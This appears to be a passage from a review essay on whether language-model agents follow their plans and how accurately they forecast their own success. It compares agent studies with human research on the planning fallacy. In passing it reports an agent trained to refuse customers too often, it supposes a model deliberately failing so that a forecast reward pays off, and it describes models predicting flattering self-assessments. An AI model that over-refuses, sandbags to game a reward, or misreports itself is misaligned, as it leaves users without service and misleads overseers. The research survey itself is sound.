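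The agent's world model predicts one observation, and no part of the system predicts what the agent will do after that. The evaluator's judgement of progress presumably assumes that the agent will continue sensibly, so any forecast of the agent's own actions is implicit. In the commission example, the world model might predict that the client will send the instructions once the agent accepts. That looks like progress whether the agent finishes nine commissions in ten or one in five. Lu and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse each chosen action can be than the best one. The limit has terms for good actions the agent fails to propose, for errors in the costs and for the final choice, but none for the agent's later mistakes.

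Forecasting several steps ahead requires at least a rough self-model, because the forecast depends on assumptions about what the agent would do at each step. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), one of the methods that Lu and colleagues compared with theirs, shows the model such a forecast before each action.

In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and also had them practise predicting their current action and the next two from what they had seen so far. Success on ScienceWorld rose from 64.5% to 72.5%, although the agents made no forecasts after training. A separate forecaster that helped choose among eight candidate actions raised success from 69% to 72% for the agent without forecasting practice, but did not help the agent that had practised. The practice seems to have improved the agent's choices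 directly.

However, the model learned only from successful attempts, so it was predicting what it does when it succeeds. When Yu and colleagues included failed attempts, the reward dropped to zero within a few training steps, because the model was also learning to imitate its failures. The helpful training was therefore closer to learning good plans than to gaining an accurate self-model. In simulated airline customer service, many of the easy successes were refusals, so training only on successes taught the agent to refuse too often, and its success rate fell from 26.2% to 16.2%.

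### How often agents follow their plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then work in the ReAct format with the plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between. By this standard, agents followed 22–27% of their plans on ALFWorld and 12–25% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs). On two sets of web tasks, they followed 28–45% (Mind2Web) and 42–68% (WebArena).

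Agents followed short plans far more often than long ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B followed about 50% of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. If it had followed each step independently with the same probability, about 0.86 to match the 50%, it would have followed about 36% of the plans with six or seven steps. Longer plans were probably for harder tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The automatic check of whether a plan was followed is also imprecise, as it agreed only modestly with two human judges, who agreed no better with each other.

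Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs under eight versions of the instructions. The designers supplied a four-phase plan, and the researchers checked whether the agent went through each phase. An agent that patches the date parser without testing anything covers two of the four. Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, went through nearly all the phases in order. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. When the instructions moved the reproduction test to after the patch, Devstral-small usually still wrote the test first. Without any plan, it still followed most of the standard one, presumably because it had learned that routine in training.

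Agents also commonly drift off course when they have no particular plan to follow. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests agents that must find and combine many software tools, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash often began on a workable path and then left every path that led to the solution. This accounted for over 70% of each model's classified failures.

### Whether following the plan helps

In Liu and colleagues' study, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely on bugs they fixed than on bugs they failed to fix. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly less closely on bugs it fixed, probably because it follows the plan more closely on hard problems. Comparing an agent's successes with its failures is therefore weak evidence of the plan's effect.

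Changing the plan is a better test of its influence. Removing it made all four models less successful. The loss was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least, so a plan can influence an agent that doesn't carry out every step. Omitting the plan's reproduction or validation phase generally lowered success more than removing the whole plan, though DeepSeek-R1's losses came largely from malformed commands. Agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. For these bugs, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then keep changing the patch to pass it.

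Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce a plan by controlling which step the model works on. One keeps the original plan, and another revises the remaining steps when necessary. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks and model | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, fixed | Enforced, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
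| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 |

A plan that the agent could ignore made little difference. Enforcing the plan helped a great deal in some cases, most of all for Gemma-4, and barely at all in others. Some of the gain may come from giving the model one small task at a time rather than from making it follow the plan. Oota and colleagues report higher scores, up to 91.8% on ALFWorld, for a method that carries out several plans and keeps the best result, but that method gets more attempts. Three attempts with a plan divided into subtasks scored even higher.

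Another model's ratings of plan quality were almost unrelated to success on ALFWorld, with correlations no larger than 0.18. A plan can look sensible even if the agent will not or cannot carry it out.

### Reminders and replanning

Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, and all four models fixed more bugs. The reminders improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance with the plan, but the other three models' compliance stayed about the same. GPT-5 mini still covered only about 71% of the plan's phases on the bugs it fixed.

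Reminders don't replace a record of what has happened. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, gave Llama-3.1-70B household tasks and deleted older text from its context window. The model succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history and 22.0% with only the recent messages. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding reminders gave 24.7%. An agent that no longer knows where it left a mug will have trouble following an instruction to put it in the microwave.

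The evidence on how often agents should replan is mixed. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, made a Llama model replan at fixed intervals in two simulated worlds, and it did best at intermediate frequencies. In one of them, it retraced its path most when it replanned at every step. But *PilotRL* (2025) found that updating the plan every five steps instead of every step reduced success by 14.96%. That agent had trained with a fresh plan at every step, so it may have done worse simply because it was not used to following old plans.

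Agents can save most of the effort of replanning by doing it only when they have a reason to. In the cooperative game studied in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent that replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations made about 2 new plans per game and scored 1,533. When it replanned every ten steps instead, it made 43 and scored 1,490. Bratman's habits of reconsideration are meant to save effort in the same way.

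Replanning also makes adherence harder to interpret. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), one round of replanning reduced the share of plan steps that exactly matched a human's plan from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. An agent that drops its first plan for the date bug after finding the fault in the form is right to do so, although a strict check would count the change as drift.

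### Does the agent need to forecast its own drift?

On one reading of these studies, an agent doesn't need to predict its later actions because the plan in its context window causes them. Experiments that alter the text partly support this. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied reasoning from one decision in a grid world into another and made the model act immediately. Its action followed the copied reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited an agent's finished reasoning so that it described a locked file as unlocked. In one case the edited text still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch the file, and the agent left it alone. It seems to have relied more on that conclusion than on what the text said about the lock.

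Both experiments concern an action that comes straight after the reasoning, but a plan has to work over many steps. Mehta and Datta compared the model's internal activity with and without the exchange in which it wrote its plan. The difference shrank from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. The text of the first action may already have carried some of the plan forward, so the drop doesn't show that the model forgot it. In a Qwen model, the difference grew over time. Still, the low adherence that Oota and colleagues found fits poorly with the idea that a written plan determines what the agent will do.

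On the other reading, a planner that ignores its tendency to drift will choose plans it cannot carry out. Suppose an agent can fix the date bug with a thorough seven-step plan or a rough four-step one. The thorough plan works 90% of the time if the agent follows it and the rough one 70%, and either works 20% of the time if it drifts. With Gemma's rates of about 5% and 50%, the thorough plan is worth

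0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235,

and the rough one 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. An agent that assumes it will follow its plan picks the worse one.

How much this matters depends on how often the agent succeeds after departing from its plan. If it still succeeds 60% of the time, the plans are worth 0.615 and 0.65, so a forecast hardly helps. Real agents often recover. DeepSeek-V4 followed 27% of its ALFWorld plans but solved 48% of the tasks, so if the automatic check is right, at least a fifth of its runs succeeded after departing from the plan.

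Agents follow longer plans less closely, and a plan's apparent quality is only weakly linked to its success. Both findings favour the second reading. But these studies did not test it directly by giving agents their own adherence rates and checking whether they then chose better plans. They also used mostly small or older models, and stronger ones may drift less.

Some methods deal with drift without forecasting it. Enforcing the plan removes the model's choice to depart from it, and training can bring plans and actions closer together. Paglieri and colleagues rewarded a small Llama model for how well it did in a survival game after writing its own plans, so it received less reward when it could not carry them out. After training, it completed 20% of its plans, up from 16%, and was better at dropping plans that no longer suited the situation. It never finished the game with its own plans,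 but it became good enough at following instructions to finish with plans that a person wrote. Like a SARSA agent that learns to keep away from a cliff, the model can adapt to its own weaknesses without representing them as a probability.

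## How well people and language models forecast their own success

An agent deciding whether to accept the commission needs to know whether its p is above 1/3. Psychologists have studied such forecasts since the 1970s, mostly by asking people when they will finish a task. More recently, AI researchers have begun to ask language models how likely they are to succeed.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's tendency to expect their own project to go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. They contrasted the inside view, in which a forecaster works out how she will carry out this particular task, with the outside view, in which she asks how long similar tasks have taken. *Backward planning* reports that researchers have since found that people underestimate how long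 many personal, academic and work-related tasks will take.

The best-known evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it could, and a date if everything went as badly as it could.

| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished by then |
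|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half of the students finished even by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delays because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

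In another study, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about the work going according to plan. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past experience.

Reminding people of their record does not necessarily improve their forecasts. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Before making a forecast, some students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

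| Before forecasting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled past work and applied it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Students who only recalled their past work were still too optimistic. Those who used it to forecast the new task were right on average, but their individual forecasts were no more accurate, because they overestimated as often as they underestimated.

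Strotz's sophisticated chooser forecasts its later self as it would another person. Buehler and colleagues also tested how well people forecast others, by asking other students to predict when participants in the unprompted group would finish. These observers knew each participant's own forecast and had read the participant's plans, record or both. They predicted an average of 8.5 days, but the participants took 6.8. The observers' errors were at least as large as the participants' own, though the observers overestimated the time and the participants underestimated it. Fedyk found that people predict others' present bias better than their own, but outsiders seem no more accurate about completion times.

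### Forecasting from present intentions

People also have to predict whether they will do something at all. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes experiments on this that Koehler and Poon published in 2006. Koehler and Poon argued that people start from how strongly they now intend to act, then adjust too little for anything that might help or hinder them.

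In one experiment, students predicted whether they would give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Their predictions closely followed the strength of their intentions. The difference in donation rates between students with stronger and weaker intentions was smaller than their predictions implied, and only about 20% of students gave blood.

In another study, students estimated how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research project. When the researchers called the students' help crucial rather than merely useful, the students reported stronger intentions and predicted a higher chance of taking part, but they were hardly more likely to do so. A reminder just before the survey made participation considerably more likely, but students who knew they would get one did not predict a much higher chance.

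An agent that forecasts in this way may turn down help that it needs. Suppose it finishes three commissions in ten on its own and five in ten with reminders, which cost 1. Accepting a commission is then worth 15 × 0.5 − 5 − 1 = 1.5 with reminders and −0.5 without them. If the agent's intention is strong, it may set p at 0.8 in both cases, accept, and see no reason to pay for reminders. Wudarzewski, in *Great Expectations*, found the same mistake in people, who typically benefited from a reminder but undervalued it when deciding whether to pay for one.

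Poon and colleagues tested whether people make such predictions because they overlook obstacles. They asked shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish a home or gardening project within 30 days. Having some of the shoppers first consider what might get in the way did not correct their predictions, and neither did similar prompts in two other studies. Poon and colleagues concluded that people can acknowledge the obstacles and still rely too much on their intentions. Grice held that people infer what they will do partly from what they have decided, and these experiments suggest that they give the decision too much weight as evidence.

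### Getting the level right and getting the order right

The thesis students' forecasts were too early on average, but students who predicted later finishes generally did finish later. The same distinction applies to probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it will complete than to those it won't.

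Suppose an agent finishes 90% of its easy commissions and 10% of its hard ones, and clients offer it equal numbers of each. If it sets p, its estimated chance of success, at 0.5 for every commission, it is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between easy and hard ones. It accepts them all and earns an average of 15 × 0.5 − 5 = 2.5 per offer. If it instead sets p at 0.9 for the easy ones and 0.1 for the hard ones, it accepts only the easy ones. Each earns 15 × 0.9 − 5 = 8.5 on average, and because they make up half the offers, the agent averages 4.25 per offer.

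An overconfident agent might set p at 0.95 for easy commissions and 0.4 for hard ones. Both values are above 1/3, so it accepts every commission and earns no more than the agent that cannot tell easy commissions from hard ones.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for an agent that guesses and 1 for an agent that ranks every success above every failure. In the example, it is 0.9 for both agents that can tell easy from hard.

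Reference-class forecasting, which Kahneman developed with Dan Lovallo, mainly improves calibration. *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains that the forecaster collects a sample of similar projects, finds the distribution of their costs or durations, and compares the new project with it. Flyvbjerg's simpler version compares the predicted and actual costs of many past projects.

The ratio of actual to predicted time for the thesis students is 55.5/33.9, or about 1.64. A forecaster using them as a reference class could multiply the next student's estimate by this ratio, turning 30 days into 49. Doing this for every student would remove the average error but would not change which student the forecaster expected to finish first.

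### Asking language models before and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, this agent could read the existing code but not run or change it. During the work it could see the unfinished attempt, and afterward it could see the completed patch. In one version of the final check, researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates.

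| Model | Actual success | Before | Three quarters through | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The paper's abstract highlights the gap between Gemini's 77% and its actual 22%. That estimate comes after the work, too late to help an agent decide whether to accept it. The estimates in the "before" column are the relevant ones for the commission. If the commission is a typical task from this set, they give the following values for accepting it:

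| Model | Value at its own estimate | Value at its actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 5.50 | 0.25 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 9.85 | −1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.60 | −0.95 |

All three models would accept, but Gemini and Claude should decline. GPT overestimates its success rate by 35 percentage points and Claude by 37, but GPT's error doesn't change its decision because its actual success rate is just above the break-even rate of 1/3. If the penalty for failure were 6 instead of 5, GPT's expected value from accepting would be 16 × 0.35 − 6 = −0.4, and accepting would be the wrong decision for it too.

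A model could avoid some of these losses by choosing among tasks, if it could tell which ones it would complete. But the estimates made before the work had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, which hardly varied its estimates. The AUROC was slightly lower for all three models after they saw the finished patch, though these differences could be due to chance.

Looking for bugs made the models less overconfident. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for faulty ones, so anyone who knew GPT's record could have made nearly the same correction by subtracting a fixed amount.

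### Confidence during the work

GPT's and Claude's estimates of their chances of success usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the drop was little use as a warning of failure.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in several Claude models. They gave ten models about 500 software tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

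The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while the other study used a separate agent to inspect the work. An agent may be slow to see faults in an approach it has chosen. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so they do not establish this explanation.

### Learning from recent failures

The models in these experiments had no record of how they had done on similar tasks. But when Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, the models learned after each one they accepted whether they had succeeded, and the results stayed in their context windows. The researchers also told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

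The researchers chose tasks so that each model would succeed at half of them, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little but became much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts from the fifth onward, and its profits rose. It earned more by making better use of its estimates, as the overconfident agent in the earlier example could by raising its threshold, even though it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do.

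Barkan and colleagues' main evidence that the models' decisions fitted their estimates is that each model nearly always accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The threshold could vary with how much the model had earned so far. From the thresholds, they worked out how much the models valued gains and losses. If a model that has earned nothing is indifferent at a probability of 0.6, and gaining $1 is worth 1 to it, then losing $1 must be worth −1.5, because

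0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1.5) = 0.

By this measure, all the models were averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues also checked that the models preferred more money to less, but this check adds little, because the calculation gives that result for any thresholds between 0 and 1. The models also gave their estimate and decision in a single reply. The two were largely consistent, but a model might have chosen its estimate to suit a decision it was already inclined to make.

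### How far this resembles the planning fallacy

People who commit the planning fallacy know that similar projects ran late but disregard this. A model that starts a task with no memory of earlier attempts lacks that knowledge. The contract experiment is a closer parallel because the models could see their failures and still overestimated their chances, much like Buehler's students who only recalled their past work.

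People's optimism also applies mainly to their own work, whereas a model may be just as optimistic about another model's. In a small test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Gemini gave its own patches a 72% chance of being correct and GPT's patches 91%. GPT rated its own patches higher, at 74% compared with 51% for Gemini's. But both models were too optimistic about both sets of patches, so favouring their own work cannot fully explain their overconfidence.

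Buehler's students and the models also make different kinds of forecast. The students were wrong about when they would finish their theses, but at least 33 of the 37 eventually handed one in, so a forecast that they would finish at all would usually have been right. An agent with the planning fallacy could likewise underestimate how long the work will take and still have an accurate p if the commission has no deadline, but the same error could make its p far too high if the deadline is tight.

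The causes of the errors may also differ. Koehler and Poon attribute people's errors to the weight people give their own intentions. The studies of language models did not measure anything like the strength of an intention, so they provide no evidence that models err for this reason.

### Training a model to forecast its own success

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. In the main experiment, the model practised household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation. It earned a reward for completing the task and another for the accuracy of its forecasts. If the model stated a probability c, the reward for accuracy was

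1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A model does best under this rule by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.35.

Rewarding accuracy alone would create the problem Rabinowicz raised about bets. A model that predicted failure with certainty and then failed on purpose would earn the full reward of 1. Hathidara also rewarded success, and the model's success rate stayed at about 20%.

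Training improved calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and its observed success rates from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails, which lowered its average estimate from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer, so a model could achieve a small gap by estimating 0.06 at every step.

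The model also became somewhat better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Over the first three steps of an attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then separated two abilities that this figure combines. The trained model was better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second simulation, TextWorld, it did improve at telling such attempts apart, but only early in an attempt.

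An agent deciding whether to accept a task mainly needs to recognise which tasks it will fail. Once it has started, it needs to judge how its current attempt is going so that it can decide whether to continue, start again or ask for help. Hathidara's training therefore helps more with the decision at stage 1 than with the later ones. The experiment used a weak model and only one training run for each version of the reward, and a stronger model might learn more.

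### Why early doubts say little about later failure

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early in an attempt an agent's confidence becomes informative. Five models answered questions that took many searches, giving a confidence score at each step. At the end of an attempt, the score distinguished right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words did no better.

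Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing course. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, agents announced a change of approach in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with Nobel-winning pupils, and found the answer only when it combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% along the way, even though it went on to succeed.

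An agent in this position has to forecast its own later actions. Suppose its current approach has a 0.2 chance of working, and it will try up to three others, each with the same chance, if it fails. Its chance of success is then

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

A forecast of 0.2 is accurate for the current plan but doesn't account for later replanning. The replanner in the two-door problem makes a similar mistake.

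This explains why the agents' early confidence is a poor guide to which attempts will succeed, but not why it is too high. Halfway through an attempt, their confidence averaged 77%, but they succeeded in only 31% of attempts. They may have overestimated their current approach, their ability to find a better one, or both.

An agent's confidence was almost unrelated to its success before its last change of course, but predicted success steadily better afterward. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for easy and hard questions. Steps after the last change also come later in the task, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so changing course may account for only part of the improvement.

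Coding tasks provide some further support. Agents working at a command line change files as they go, which makes it harder to abandon an approach, and they changed course less often. Halfway through these tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across the three models tested.

In the search tasks, the agent produced more correct answers in a similar number of steps when it acted on low confidence at the end of an attempt rather than partway through. One method had the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let it finish and restarted the whole attempt if its final confidence was below 90%.

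### Whether the forecast must come from self-knowledge

An agent's forecast of its own behaviour could come from special knowledge of itself, from its record, which someone else could also read, or from general knowledge of how similar agents behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried to separate these sources. They measured how often language models behaved in certain ways across nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each subject. The models then predicted their own rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means the predictions were useless.

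| Who predicts, and from what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the exact questions, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |

The other model in the third row was always Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at reading records than some of the models it was predicting. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's. Prediction seems to depend on the record, and a model gains nothing from having produced it.

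The last two rows support the same conclusion. Models predicted equally well whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general. Their predictions about themselves correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Asking about the model itself did clearly make the predictions more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models working from a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer and larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

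In earlier work, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses and took the models' success as evidence that they have privileged access to themselves. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic had also reported that models can sometimes detect their own internal states, and that more capable models are better at it.

These findings may be compatible, because Binder's models predicted their response to a single prompt, while the newer results concern how often a model behaves in some way across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes something about its response when it processes the prompt, so training can teach it to report what it has computed. It does not compute a rate across many situations at any one time. An agent's probability of finishing a commission after weeks of work is more like such a rate than a single response,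 so the newer results are more relevant to it.

Training models on their own records did not solve the problem. The four models that Blandfort and Pawar trained this way learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting, so their forecasts could describe how they behaved before the training. Self-AIXI has a related difficulty, because adding a policy to the list it considers may change what it does.

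### Forecasting success and forecasting actions

The studies of long software tasks did not separate agents that gave up from agents whose work failed, so their success rates correspond to p = qs, where q is the chance that the agent keeps working and s is the chance that the work then succeeds.

Knowing p is enough to decide whether to accept, but not to decide what would help. Suppose p is 0.36, and accepting is therefore worth 0.4. The agent might have q = 0.4 and s = 0.9, or q = 0.9 and s = 0.4. In the first case, a supervisor who charges 2 and keeps the agent working until the end would raise p to 0.9, and the commission would be worth 6.5 after the fee. In the second case, the supervisor would raise p only to 0.4, and the agent would lose 1 after the fee. An agent that knows only its overall success rate cannot tell whether to hire the supervisor.

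Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the two forecasts also need different evidence. One of their nine sets of tests measured how often models answered questions correctly in various subjects. The models mostly found the same subjects hard, so the average of the other models' scores predicted a model's own scores with a correlation of 0.83. A model with no record of its own could therefore forecast much of its success from other models' results.

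How agents choose to act can depend heavily on the model. In two sets of tests of whether agents follow rules while serving customers, Blandfort and Pawar estimated that up to about 97% of the variation they could reliably measure was specific to the model. Other models' behaviour was a poor predictor of a given model's behaviour, with correlations of −0.09 and 0.38. Models that used their own records also predicted poorly, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.01. Showing models how each interaction began gave correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22, perhaps because what they did depended on what happened later.
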